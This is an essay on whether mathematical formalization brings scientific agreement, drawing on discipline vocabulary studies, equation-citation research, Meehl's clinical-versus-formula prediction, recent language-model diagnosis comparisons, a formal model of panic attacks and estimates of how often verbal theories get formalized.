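Entropy measures how evenly a text is spread over its vocabulary. Suppose a discipline has only four words. If its researchers use all four equally often, entropy is at its maximum and consensus is 0. If one word makes up 70 per cent of the text and the others 10 per cent each, consensus is about 0.32.

They also measured how much researchers kept using the same common words from one three-year period to the next, which they call stability at the core. They counted how many words came and went as well, and treat this as a sign of rapid discovery.

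The natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on all three measures. Among the social sciences, economics and psychology showed more consensus than sociology and political science. On stability, the order was physics, chemistry, mathematics, economics, biology, psychology, sociology and political science. On rapid discovery, however, chemistry ranked first, and economics and psychology ranked below sociology and political science.

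These results only loosely fit the claim that mathematical disciplines agree more, since mathematics came third on stability. The samples also differed greatly in length. For the last three years, physics had about 983,000 words and sociology about 58,000. As a sample grows, it picks up more rare words, which raises the highest possible entropy faster than the actual entropy. A longer sample therefore tends to get a higher consensus score even if researchers don't agree more. Chance differences between periods also matter less in a longer sample, which makes it look more stable. Evans and colleagues got similar results with broader samples of each discipline, but broader samples can still differ in length.

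Researchers who use the same words can also disagree about the subject. For example, two economists can both write "inflation" in every abstract and disagree completely about what causes it.

### Molecular biology and ecology

Comparing fields within biology could show whether mathematics and consensus go together. Fanelli and Glänzel compared molecular biology and biochemistry, as one group, with plant and animal science and ecology, as another. They predicted that the molecular group would look like harder science, and it did on nearly every measure. Yet molecular genetics settled much of its core in words and diagrams, while ecologists have used equations to model population growth and competition since the 1920s. Ecology may therefore be the more mathematical field despite having less consensus.

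Testing this requires equation counts for each field, and good ones seem to exist only for ecology. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) counted the equations set on a separate line in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998. The average was 0.43 per page, and 402 of the papers had none. A similar count for *Physical Review Letters*, a leading physics journal, gave about 1.2 per page.

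No comparable count for molecular biology seems to exist. *Viziometrics* (2016), a large survey of figures in scientific papers, found that cell biology papers have relatively many photographs per page. But it left out equations, because a single image can contain any number of them.

Molecular biologists very probably use fewer equations to state their theories, but this is an inference from a few famous examples. The categories also don't match well. Two of the three journals in the equation count specialize in evolution or in theory-minded work, whereas the ecology category in the citation data also includes applied environmental research. A typical ecology paper in Fanelli and Glänzel's sample may have contained hardly any mathematics.

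If the inference is right, Comte's explanation fits this case better than Storer's. A molecular biologist can purify an enzyme and study it in a tube, but an ecologist can't do that with a forest. Storer argued that researchers agree because they can check each other's mathematics. Molecular biologists do borrow mathematics from chemistry and physics, but this doesn't support his argument, because few of them check the mathematics behind their instruments.

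### Whether mathematics comes first

If someone counted equations in every discipline and found that the most mathematical ones agree most, there would be several possible explanations. Mathematics might have produced the agreement, as Storer thought. Researchers might have had to agree on what to measure before anyone could write a useful equation. Or simple subject matter could have produced both the mathematics and the agreement, since it is easier to model and leaves less room for dispute. Fanelli and Glänzel favour the complexity of the subject matter as the cause, though they concede that the causes are "far from understood". Each explanation would lead to the same ranking, so we can't tell which is right by comparing disciplines at a single time.

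In economics, it is hard to tell how much mathematics contributes to the stability of the field's vocabulary. Evans and colleagues suggest that this stability may be related to the growing influence of mathematical models. But they also cite research on how economists set themselves apart from other social scientists through whom they cite and how they expect each other to behave. A profession that keeps outsiders away would use a stable vocabulary even without mathematical models.

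Following fields over time could show whether agreement rises after they adopt mathematics. Researchers could use Evans and colleagues' method for this if they also counted equations in the same articles. The study would have to span decades, because anyone who stopped in the 1940s might have mistaken Hull's postulates about learning for a lasting shared theory.

Scientists can agree for a long time and still be wrong. In 1950 most geologists still agreed that continents don't move, and a study of their references and vocabulary would have found that consensus but no sign that it was mistaken. These methods can measure how settled a field looks, but we need predictions and experiments to check whether its answer is right.

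### How readers respond to equations

Storer's argument also assumes that scientists read each other's mathematics. Fawcett and Higginson suspected that many biologists don't, so they compared the number of equations per page in each of the 649 papers with the citations it had received by 2011, excluding self-citations. Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28 per cent fewer citations. If a paper with no equations would get 50 citations, a similar one with two per page would get about 26.

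The drop came mainly from non-theoretical papers, which gave 35 per cent fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Fawcett and Higginson identified theoretical papers by looking for words like "model" in the title or abstract, a method that was right about 85 per cent of the time in a check of 200 papers. Theorists weren't put off by equations, and they tended to cite long papers more if these had many of them. Equations in an appendix made no difference to citations from either group. Fawcett and Higginson therefore advise theorists to explain their equations more fully, or to move some to an appendix.

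Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, reanalysed the data and allowed the effect to vary by journal. In *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory than the other journals, each additional equation per page was associated with about twice as many citations. He also pointed out that equations and theory occur together, so the data can't show whether readers avoid the equations or the theory. Biologists might ignore theoretical papers until somebody has tested the theories, which would be sensible because most new theories are wrong. In that case, moving the equations to an appendix would not bring the paper more citations.

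Gibbons's second point seems to rule out attributing the 28 per cent to equations alone. Researchers could isolate the equations' effect by giving biologists the same theoretical paper with and without them.

Researchers disagree about whether equations reduce a paper's citations even in physics, where readers are used to them. In 2015 the physicists Jonathan Kollmer, Thorsten Pöschel and Jason Gallas plotted citations against equations for papers in *Physical Review Letters* and reported no relationship. Higginson and Fawcett (2016) objected in *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’* that the physicists had judged this from graphs without a statistical test. They applied the same kind of test as before to the physics data and found 6 per cent fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016) answered in their *Reply to Comment on ‘Are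 physicists afraid of mathematics?’* that such trends are too unreliable to justify blaming mathematics for a lack of citations.

A statistical test is better than looking at a graph, and this one found a small drop. But the test has the same weakness as the biology study, because physics papers with many equations also differ from the others in subject and audience. News reports that physicists avoid mathematics greatly exaggerated the finding, as the physics blog Backreaction (2016) complained.

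The much larger drop in biology suggests that mathematics unites a field only if most of its members can follow it. In ecology and evolution, equations may divide theorists from everyone else more than they unite the field. Citations are only a rough measure of agreement, however, since people also cite papers to attack them.

Readers who can't follow an equation may be impressed by it. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 Americans through an online labour market, all of whom said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. He asked them to rate the quality of two published studies from 0 to 100, judging from the abstracts. One study was about how foragers share food, and the other was about how a criminal record affects the chances of finding work. He chose one of the two abstracts at random and added a sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction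 times. The sentence described a mathematical model and included an equation that meant nothing in its new setting.

On average, people rated the study with the nonsense equation 4.7 points higher than the other study. The difference was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and 13.9 among those with degrees in other fields such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the study with the equation 1.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 16 people had medical degrees, too few to conclude much about that group.

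The participants earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work, and only 12 per cent had a doctorate, so specialists reviewing papers in their own field might be harder to fool. Eriksson also notes that he didn't test whether mathematical training protected the scientists. Experience with research didn't seem to help, since the equation impressed people who had read more than 100 research reports at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100. If the effect carries over to real research, a field could agree on a mathematical theory because its members admired the equations, without the checking that Storer thought made mathematics so valuable.

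## What clinical fields show about formulas and judgment

Medicine is a good place to check whether formulas deserve the respect people give them, because whether patients recover doesn't depend on what their doctors think of formulas. For about a century, researchers have compared fixed formulas with doctors and psychologists at predicting the same outcomes, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. This result is awkward for clinicians, but it has less bearing on whether medicine needs formal theories than people on either side tend to assume.

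### The case for clinical judgment

Defenders of clinical judgment start from how much patients differ. An old man with pneumonia may seem confused but have no fever and hardly any cough. A doctor who has treated several such men may suspect pneumonia at once, though she might struggle to say which detail reminded her of them. Doctors learn to hear a heart murmur, or to judge how ill a child looks, by examining many patients alongside a more experienced colleague. These skills seem hard to put into an equation.

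Claude Bernard, the French physiologist who discovered that the liver makes sugar, warned in 1865 against putting physiology into equations too early. He thought scientists knew a few of the conditions that affect most processes in a living body, but not countless others. His examples came from two researchers in Dorpat, Bidder and Schmidt, who had collected 5.64 grams of saliva in an hour from one gland of a 16-kilogram dog. To estimate the daily amount for a man, they doubled this because the glands come in pairs, multiplied by four because a man weighs four times as much, and multiplied by 24 for the hours in a day, which gave a little over a kilogram. But paired glands tend to take turns, saliva flows mainly at meals, and the two men had stimulated the dog's mouth with vinegar. They also drew up a balance sheet of everything that entered and left a cat, without realizing that she was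 pregnant, and recorded her kittens as excretions.

Bernard disliked averages even more. He mocked a physiologist who took urine from a railway station urinal, used by travellers of all nations, to analyse average European urine. He argued that a doctor who averages the symptoms of many patients describes a patient who doesn't exist. Bernard wanted to know the exact conditions under which something always happens.

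Yet he expected physiology to become mathematical eventually. Although people quote him against mathematics in medicine, he objected only to introducing it too early, because "qualitative must necessarily precede quantitative study of phenomena".

### Meehl's comparison

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who also practised psychotherapy, published a short book on whether clinicians predict better than formulas. He found about twenty studies that compared the two, and the clinicians clearly predicted better in at most one.

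Meehl separated two steps that the case for judgment treats as one, collecting information about a patient and combining it into a prediction. His comparisons concern the second step. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), he and William Grove defined two ways of doing it. Clinicians combine information by informal thought and sometimes by discussing the case with colleagues, whereas a mechanical method uses a fixed procedure such as an equation. The equation can include a doctor's impression of how ill a child looks, as long as she records it as a number. So the formulas' success doesn't show that trained perception is worthless.

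A good example of a mechanical method comes from the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, who in 1965 looked for a way to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their answers to a long personality questionnaire, the MMPI. It has a number of scales, and on each the average person scores 50. Goldberg's rule uses five of them:

score = L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

L measures how far people present themselves in an implausibly good light. The other scales are named after old diagnoses: paranoia, schizophrenia, hysteria and psychasthenia (roughly, obsessive worry). The rule classifies a patient as neurotic if the total is below 45, and as psychotic otherwise. For example, a patient might score 50, 65, 70, 72 and 75, in that order. The first three scores add up to 185 and the last two to 147. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives a total of 38, so the patient is classified as neurotic. If the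 schizophrenia score had been 80 instead of 70, the total would have been 48 and the classification psychotic.

A formula simple enough to work out by hand from questionnaire scores agreed with the hospital's diagnosis for about 70 per cent of 861 patients. Goldberg gave the same questionnaire results to 29 judges, some of them experienced psychologists. They averaged 62 per cent, and the best judge reached 67 per cent.

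### The 136 studies

The standard evidence on this question is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues that combines the results of 136 studies. In each study, both a human judge and a mechanical method had predicted something about people's health or behaviour, such as a diagnosis, the outcome of a treatment or whether a prisoner would reoffend. The researchers left out subjects like the weather and horse races, put the accuracy of both methods on a common scale and treated small differences as ties.

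In the main count, the mechanical method was substantially better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, with the other 65 close to ties. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods clearly won in 33 to 47 per cent of studies and clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent. Mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. More experienced clinicians did not close the gap. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, although one would expect someone who can read people to have an advantage there.

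Nearly half the comparisons were ties, so the usual summary, that formulas beat experts, is a little too strong. But a tie is enough reason for a hospital to use the formula, because it saves an hour of a specialist's time.

Such crude rules seem to do well largely because they are consistent. A formula always gives the same answer for the same scores, while a psychologist may give different answers at different times. In 1970 Goldberg fitted a formula to each judge's decisions to imitate how that judge weighed the scales. In most cases the formula was more accurate than the judge, because the judge knew something useful about the questionnaire but applied it unevenly.

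Meehl knew that a formula can leave out a decisive fact. If an equation gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has broken his leg, we should ignore the equation. But Meehl worried that clinicians find such exceptions too often. Nearly every patient seems special to a doctor who knows them well, so a doctor who overrides the formula whenever a patient seems special will often be wrong.

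Bernard's complaint about averages also applies to formulas, since they are built from other people's records. Meehl's answer was to imagine being forced to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver with one loaded chamber and a revolver with five. Nobody would say that the choice doesn't matter because averages don't apply to a single case. Meehl is right about prediction, but Bernard wanted to know what was happening inside the patient so that a doctor could change it, and we can't learn that from the odds.

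### AI systems against doctors

To use Meehl's formulas, someone had to choose a few variables and turn each into a number. Large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text, can work directly from a patient's notes.

The most careful comparison with doctors so far comes from a Boston emergency department. In *Performance of a large language model*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians the records of 76 real patients at three points: on arrival, after an emergency doctor had seen them, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists of possible diagnoses without being told which came from the model, and they could hardly ever tell. On arrival, the model's list included the right diagnosis or something very close to it for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the physicians. By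 admission, one physician had nearly caught up, with 60 to the model's 62, while the other had 53.

The model was therefore most useful when the records contained the least information. One reason for caution is that the two scorers gave the same score only 54 per cent of the time. Another is that, in a separate test on teaching cases, an earlier version of the model was not significantly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that would be most dangerous to miss. But o1 dates from 2024, and newer models are considerably stronger.

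Microsoft's MAI-DxO system simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, request information and weigh the evidence. *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that researchers tested it on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency admissions. Each case began with a little information, and the system or the doctor had to decide what else to ask for before making a diagnosis. MAI-DxO was right in 83.2 per cent of the journal cases and 80.3 per cent of the emergency ones. Generalist doctors were right in 36.1 and 46.8 per cent. The journal publishes its cases because they are hard, and a generalist would normally send such patients to a specialist, so the first gap probably exaggerates the difference. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still large.

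Asking questions in a sensible order also saves money. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reports that, on an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's o3 model working alone diagnosed 78.6 per cent of cases correctly while ordering $7,850 of tests per case. One setting of MAI-DxO reached 79.9 per cent with $2,397 of tests per case.

Some doctors reject such comparisons altogether. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls their conclusions "scientifically invalid" because giving doctors only a written summary favors the machine. The objection is partly right. These studies, like Meehl's, mostly test how well people and machines combine information that a clinician has already collected. They are still good evidence about that skill, but bad evidence for replacing doctors.

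*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* reports a less favourable result for the models. It compared seven of them with the urgency ratings that doctors at a Greek hospital had given to 39,375 patients, and the best two agreed with the doctors 61.7 per cent of the time. But because the study treated the doctors' ratings as correct, it would have counted a model's correction of a doctor's mistake as an error.

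There is little evidence that patients do better when language models are used in their care. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) cites a review that found 4,609 studies of language models in clinical medicine, of which 1,048 used data from real patients and 19 were prospective randomized trials.

### Better predictions without a theory of disease

None of this shows that medicine has or needs a formal theory of disease. Goldberg's rule doesn't explain psychosis. He found it by testing which combinations of scores separated the two groups, and no theory implied that one should add the L scale and subtract the hysteria scale. The rule is formal, but it only predicts, just as AlphaFold 2 predicts how proteins fold without a theory of folding that anyone can read.

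The rule's categories also came from psychiatrists. It predicted which of two labels a hospital would use, and it would have done so equally well if the labels had been poor ones. In 1980 American psychiatrists dropped neurosis as a major category from their diagnostic manual. They could not have decided whether to do that from how well the rule predicted the old label.

The study of Chinese medicine compares 16 language models with 60 practitioners at diagnosing patients and writing prescriptions, and experts judge the reports without knowing who or what wrote them. A model could easily do better than the practitioners. That would show it is good at traditional Chinese medicine as practitioners understand it, but not whether the theory behind the prescriptions is true.

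Language models are mathematical throughout, but their medical knowledge comes from textbooks, case reports and other writing, nearly all of it in words rather than formulas. MAI-DxO works by simulating a discussion of the case among doctors. Its success may be a victory for formal methods over clinical judgment, but it is also evidence of how much usable knowledge doctors had put into prose.

It is harder to establish whether the models understand disease as doctors do. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on their diagnoses and the reasons they gave, across 3,033 case-model pairs. The two scores always differed by less than three points, and the paper concludes that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis". That conclusion is too strong, because a model could guess a diagnosis and then write a decent justification for it, as students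 sometimes do in examinations.

By Kuhn's conditions for a mature science, medical predictions should be justified by a theory. Scoring rules and language models make those predictions more consistent but don't supply the theory. When medicine does have such a theory, it is often informal. From germ theory, for example, a doctor can learn what to kill and how to keep it from spreading, which she couldn't learn from even a perfect forecast of who will fall ill.

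### Theories that don't say what they predict

Psychologists have the opposite problem from the one Goldberg solved, because they have many theories but few definite predictions. Meehl also complained in 1967 that psychological theories usually predict only that one group will score higher than another. Almost any two groups differ slightly, and a large enough sample will reveal the difference, so a completely false theory has about an even chance of getting the direction right. More precise experiments make this test easier to pass, whereas in physics they make tests harder, because a physicist predicts a particular number and a better instrument can detect smaller deviations from it. Meehl thought that, as a result, theories in much of psychology are never refuted and people just lose interest in them.

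A verbal theory can also leave unclear whether the thing it explains would happen at all. In the usual account of panic attacks, a person notices her heart racing and takes it as a sign of a heart attack. This frightens her, the fear makes her heart race faster, and the cycle repeats. The account sounds plausible, and treatments based on it work reasonably well. But it doesn't explain why most people don't panic when their hearts race on the stairs, or why an attack ever ends if fear and arousal keep increasing each other.

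*Advancing the network theory of mental disorders* (Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues, 2024) turned this account into a set of equations. It also drew on the network theory, which holds that a disorder is a system of symptoms that reinforce one another. According to the abstract, that theory had inspired a lot of research without specifying how any particular disorder works.

The core of the model has three variables: arousal A, perceived threat P, and homeostatic feedback H, which stands for the body's tendency to bring itself back to normal. In simplified form,

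change in A = a × (P − H − A)
change in P = b × (S(A) − P)

where a and b set how fast each variable changes. H rises slowly while arousal is high and fades afterwards. S is an S-shaped curve, so a little arousal causes almost no sense of threat, and then over a short range the threat rises steeply.

Some invented numbers show how this produces an attack. Let S be 0.1 when arousal is 0.3, 0.5 when it is 0.5, and 0.9 when it is 0.7, and suppose that threat adjusts almost instantly. Begin with H at zero. If climbing the stairs raises arousal to 0.3, threat is only 0.1, which is less than 0.3, so arousal falls back. If something raises arousal to 0.7, threat jumps to 0.9, which is more than 0.7, and arousal climbs further. The tipping point is 0.5. During the attack H builds up, and once it passes 0.2 the threat is no longer enough to keep arousal up at any level. Arousal then falls, the threat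 falls with it, and the attack is over.

The equations answer both questions only because of the shape of S. If threat rose in a straight line with arousal, the whole system would be linear. Doubling a push would then exactly double the response, and no tipping point would separate a flutter on the stairs from an attack. The tutorial *Analyzing multidimensional formal dynamic models in psychology* reports that Robinaugh and his colleagues tried several combinations of shapes, and that only one, with a straight line from threat to arousal and an S-curve from arousal to threat, produced the expected attacks. All the combinations fit the sentence "arousal and perceived threat reinforce each other", so people who accepted that sentence as an explanation of panic had been assuming the right curve without noticing.

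### What the model left open

The full model has more variables than these three, and its supplement, *A Detailed Overview of Model Equations*, gives an equation and a set of constants for each. Robinaugh and colleagues had to choose all of these, which meant deciding, for example, how quickly fear follows a racing heart and how long the body takes to calm itself. The verbal theory had never needed such details, and often there were no good data to supply them. In a 2019 draft of the paper, they already reported that building the model had exposed significant gaps in what was known about panic disorder.

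The model's many constants are reminiscent of Hull's equations for learning, which psychologists eventually abandoned. Robinaugh and colleagues tested their model on five features of panic disorder that they already knew about when they built it, so its success with these is modest evidence. Its predictions of things nobody has observed yet would be a much better test, and the paper's research agenda includes investigating them. Other researchers have since added a course of cognitive behavioural therapy to the model and designed a new version of the treatment that works better in simulation but has not yet been shown to work better in patients.

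The model does weaken one argument for clinical judgment, that patients differ too much for equations to describe them. Two people can obey the same equations with different constants. If one has a tipping point at 0.5 and the other at 0.8, only the first will panic easily. *Bridging the gap between complexity science and clinical practice* goes further and models a single imaginary patient, who feels her heart race in a cinema and believes that no doctor could reach her in time. This model starts from the kind of notes therapists already make, which record what sets off her fear, how she copes, and how coping brings relief now but harm that builds up later. Measuring the constants for a real patient would be the hard part.

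### Securing the phenomena first

Some critics think psychologists aren't ready to formalize their theories. In 2021 Markus Eronen and Laura Bringmann argued that psychology lacks good theories largely because it has too few robust phenomena for theories to explain, and because its concepts are often unclear and its measures of doubtful validity. Writing equations doesn't fix these problems. "Perceived threat" could mean a fear of dying, a fear of losing control or a number circled on a form. If two laboratories measure it differently, they have no reason to expect the same constants, and the S-curve that fits one set of data may not fit the other.

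This is close to what Bernard said about physiology, and it's a strong objection to formalizing everything at once. It is weaker against the panic model, because Robinaugh and colleagues largely agree with it. Their agenda begins with areas that need more rigorous description. They reached that conclusion by trying to write the equations, which suggests that an early model can help researchers find out what to measure even if most of its numbers are guesses, provided they avoid Bidder and Schmidt's mistake of believing the guesses.

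*A Network Analysis of Panic Disorder, Agoraphobia, and Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, a descriptive study published in February 2026, used diagnostic interviews with 463 patients at a psychiatric hospital to see which symptoms occur together. Bodily symptoms such as a racing heart, sweating and dizziness formed a tight cluster, with moderate links to the fear of dying and the fear of losing control. One would expect this pattern if people panic because they misread their bodies, but also if some people simply have worse attacks than others, with more symptoms of every kind. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to record heart rate and fear repeatedly in the same people, including during attacks, which last only minutes and seldom happen in a laboratory.

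## How often informal theories are later formalized

The psychologist David Clark described panic attacks as a vicious circle in 1986, and more than thirty years passed before anybody turned his account into equations. Counting how many of a large set of verbal theories were later formalized could help researchers judge whether their own might be. Nobody seems to have published such a count, and a good one is hard to make.

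### What a count would require

Estimating how often informal theories are later formalized requires a list of theories chosen without regard to what happened to them later. Philosophers learned this from a debate about whether today's theories are true. Pessimists in that debate argue that current theories will probably fail because many successful past theories turned out to be false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* explains. Their usual evidence is a list of twelve discarded theories and entities, such as phlogiston and the ether, that the philosopher Larry Laudan published in 1981. But Laudan chose his cases to support an argument, and projecting from past theories to present ones requires a random sample, as *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* points out.

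In *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992), Meehl suggested drawing middle-sized theories at random from standard textbooks and tracking statistically how they fared. He wanted to leave out "Big Theories" like Newton's and Darwin's and use ones such as the benzene ring and the transmission of tuberculosis. Such a sample would work well for counting how often theories are formalized. But he also wanted to exclude theories that hadn't survived long enough to collect many experiments, which would remove many that were abandoned before anyone could formalize them.

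Mizrahi's *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* uses a random sample. He searched three Oxford reference works for words such as "theory" and "posit", found 1,046 entries and picked 40 with a random number generator. He classed 32 as accepted, 3 as abandoned and 5 as debated, which seems to count against the view that most theories are eventually abandoned. But a chemistry dictionary mostly covers what chemists use now, so a forgotten theory had little chance of being sampled. Random sampling also doesn't prevent classification mistakes. Mizrahi classed jumping genes as debated, although Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. A better source would be the textbooks and review articles of a single past year, say 1930, because they were written before anyone could know which theories would last.

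The rate also depends on how one defines a single theory and a success. Evolving Thoughts' *The knights song or what is a scientific theory* attributes seven theories to Darwin and reports that others later worked out all but his theory of heredity mathematically, while Freud's theories still have no mathematics. The rate is one in two if Darwin and Freud each count as one case and Darwin's is a success, but six in eight if Darwin's theories are counted separately and Freud's as one. Partial formalization needs its own category, because mathematicians often formalize something related to a theory but not its core, as when they modeled epidemics but not germ theory itself.

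Finally, a count of informal theories that are later formalized needs a time limit. Park (2021), in *The Unvirtuous Prediction of the Pessimistic Induction*, complains that pessimists never say when present theories will fall, so nobody can show their prediction to be false. The prediction that somebody will formalize a theory one day has the same defect, which a deadline of, say, fifty years would remove.

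*Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) comes closest to a published count of how often informal theories are later formalized. It covers 761 major discoveries, made up of all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in science up to 2022 and 228 others from books that list the greatest scientists and discoveries. Scientists used statistical methods in 62 per cent of them and made 6 per cent without any observation or experiment. These figures describe how scientists made the discoveries, not whether anyone later formalized the theories.

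### Nine Nobel prizes

A small count can show how much depends on these choices, though it's far too small to give a base rate. *There is Nothing so Theoretical as a Good Method* (Greenwald, 2012) provides a list to use. Greenwald read the official citations and press releases for the Nobel prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1991 to 2011, and coded each award as being for theory or method. In medicine he counted 2 for theory and 21 for method, with two awards split half and half. He marked six of the method awards as having stimulated theory.

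The illustration uses all nine medicine awards with "theory" anywhere in their code. The sorting below depends on what one takes each core claim to be, and a specialist might well classify one or two cases differently.

| Core claim (year of prize) | What later mathematics describes | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Ions cross a cell's membrane through single channels that open and shut (1991) | The opening and shutting | Core formalized |
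| Cells control enzymes by adding and removing phosphate (1992) | How sharply the enzymes respond | Mathematics beside the core |
| A gene can consist of separate pieces of DNA (1993) | No theory, but programs find the pieces | Still informal |
| G-proteins relay signals from a cell's surface to its interior (1994) | How strongly hormones and drugs bind | Mathematics beside the core |
| Immune cells recognize a virus only together with the body's own markers (1996) | How many kinds of marker an animal should have | Mathematics beside the core |
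| A protein can be infectious by giving other proteins its shape (1997) | The conversion of one protein by another | Core formalized |
| Nitric oxide carries signals between cells in blood vessels (1998) | How far the gas spreads | Mathematics beside the core |
| Proteins contain signals that direct them to their place in the cell (1999) | No theory, but programs recognize the signals | Still informal |
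| Papilloma viruses cause cervical cancer (2008) | How infection spreads and what vaccination would do | Mathematics beside the core |

Ion channels are the clearest case of a formalized core. Researchers treat a channel as switching at random between states. If an open channel closes at a constant rate of 0.2 per millisecond, it stays open for 5 milliseconds on average, which researchers can check against recordings of single channels. In the equations for phosphate, by contrast, researchers assume that phosphate controls enzymes and calculate when a small change in the signal produces a large change in the response. The programs that find split genes and protein signals are formal prediction rules, so they don't formalize the theory.

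By this sorting, two of the nine cores are formalized, or 22 per cent. The figure rises to seven of nine, or 78 per cent, if any mathematical theory about the subject counts, and to all nine if the programs count as well. But it is arguably zero if specialists must have needed the mathematics before they could accept the core, because experiments seem to have persuaded them in all nine cases.

The choice of list matters just as much. Greenwald coded only three of these nine awards wholly or half as theory: those for G-proteins, protein signals and papilloma viruses. None of the three has a formalized core, so if only those three are counted, the 22 per cent falls to zero under the same definition of formalization. Other people would also have coded the prizes differently. Greenwald classed 82 per cent of the awards in his three fields as method, while *Discovery tools* counts only 149 of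 all 533 prize-winning discoveries, or 28 per cent, as discoveries of methods. The two cover different periods, but most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of method. Greenwald, for example, classed the discovery of HIV as method. Even if the nine awards were a random sample, two in nine would be compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 60 per cent.

The category for replaced theories is empty because a theorist can win the prize only for something that experiments confirm, as the physics blog 4 gravitons notes. A list of winners therefore leaves out theories that scientists abandoned before anyone formalized them. Adding the physics prizes wouldn't help, since all eight physics awards that Greenwald coded as theory were for work that was mathematical from the start. For the social sciences, The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge Suits Social Sciences* describes a list of 62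 major innovations that Karl Deutsch and two colleagues compiled. It includes Freud, but also Gandhi and Lenin, whose main innovations were not really theories that someone might later formalize.

### Waiting times

Some verbal theories are formalized within a few years, while others remain informal for generations. The table below gives rough dates for theories from earlier sections. Formalization is dated to the first lasting mathematical version of a theory's core. "So far" means up to 2026.

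| Theory | Stated in words | Core mathematized | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium and potassium in the nerve impulse | 1949 | 1952 | 3 |
| The vicious circle in panic attacks | 1986 | 2019 (draft) | 33 |
| Moving continents | 1912 | 1967 | 55 |
| Chemical bonds | about 1860 | 1927 | 67 |
| Natural selection | 1859 | 1930 | 71 |
| The operon | 1960 | not yet | 66 so far |
| The central dogma | 1957 | not yet | 69 so far |
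| The neuron doctrine | 1891 | not yet | 135 so far |
| Germ theory | 1882 | not yet | 144 so far |

Several of these dates are debatable. The date for natural selection is the year Ronald Fisher published his book on its genetics, but J. B. S. Haldane began publishing equations for selection earlier, in 1924. If Sylvester's graphs of 1878 count as the mathematics of chemical bonds, formalization took about 18 years instead of 67. These theories are also famous, so the time they took to be formalized may not be typical.

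The five theories that were later formalized took an average of 46 years. That average is probably too low even for theories like these, because it excludes the four that remain informal after more than 60 years. Counting those four as failures would be a mistake, since by the same standard natural selection would have been a failure in 1920.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose scientists stated 50 theories 80 years ago and another 50 theories 20 years ago. Mathematicians formalized 10 of the older theories in their first 20 years and 20 more in the next 60. They have formalized 10 of the younger theories so far. Anyone who counts the remaining theories as failures will report that 40 per cent of theories are formalized. But both groups had the same rate after 20 years, 20 per cent, and the older group's rate has since risen to 60 per cent.

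Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They treat these patients as unfinished observations, which count for as long as somebody has watched them and no longer. In the example, all 100 theories provide evidence about the first 20 years, and 80 of them stayed informal. Only the 40 older theories that were still informal at that point provide evidence about the next 60 years, and 20 of those stayed informal. So

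share still informal after 80 years = (80 / 100) × (20 / 40) = 0.4

which gives the right answer of 60 per cent formalized, and uses the younger theories instead of throwing them away.

This correction would matter a great deal in a real count, because most theories are recent. Mizrahi cites Ludwig Fahrbach's 2011 estimate that half of all scientific work dated from the previous 15 to 20 years, and three quarters from the previous 30 to 40. If the waits in the table are typical, mathematicians have had little time to formalize most theories.

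Chemists gave up phlogiston before anybody formalized it, so it belongs in the count with "replaced" as its final outcome. Counting phlogiston and other replaced theories as unfinished would mean assuming that they still had the same chance of being formalized as theories that scientists use.

The method also assumes that young theories will be formalized as often as old ones were. The rate may be lower if scientists formalized the easy subjects first and left the hard ones in words, or higher because computers can now explore equations that nobody could solve in 1930. However long a theory has stayed informal, we can't tell from the wait alone whether it will be formalized later or never. After 135 years, the neuron doctrine is still counted as not yet formalized, but neuroscientists don't need a mathematical version of it and don't seem to be looking for one.

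### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

People argue from track records even without a count of cases. Members of LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the risks of AI, did so at length in August 2025 after *Agent foundations* (Alex_Altair, 2025) defended a kind of mathematical AI research that involves no experiments.

An anonymous critic replied that people who expect elegant mathematics to describe the world have heard only about the abstract mathematics that physicists later found useful, and not about the far larger amount that never found a use. The critic made the same complaint about the story that Einstein supposedly said he would have felt sorry for God if the eclipse observations of 1919 had gone against his theory, which is memorable but only one example. Physics may also be a poor guide to other subjects, and so may the theory of computation, which the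 critic suspected was "sort of a one-off" in being so easy to formalize.

Another member, aysja, answered that the same selection affects experiments, since the vast majority of those are forgotten too, but nobody concludes that experimenting is hopeless. Aysja also objected that a base rate counts successes without accounting for how much each was worth. Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines all came from philosophical or mathematical thinking, and in aysja's view such concepts account for a very large share of scientific progress.

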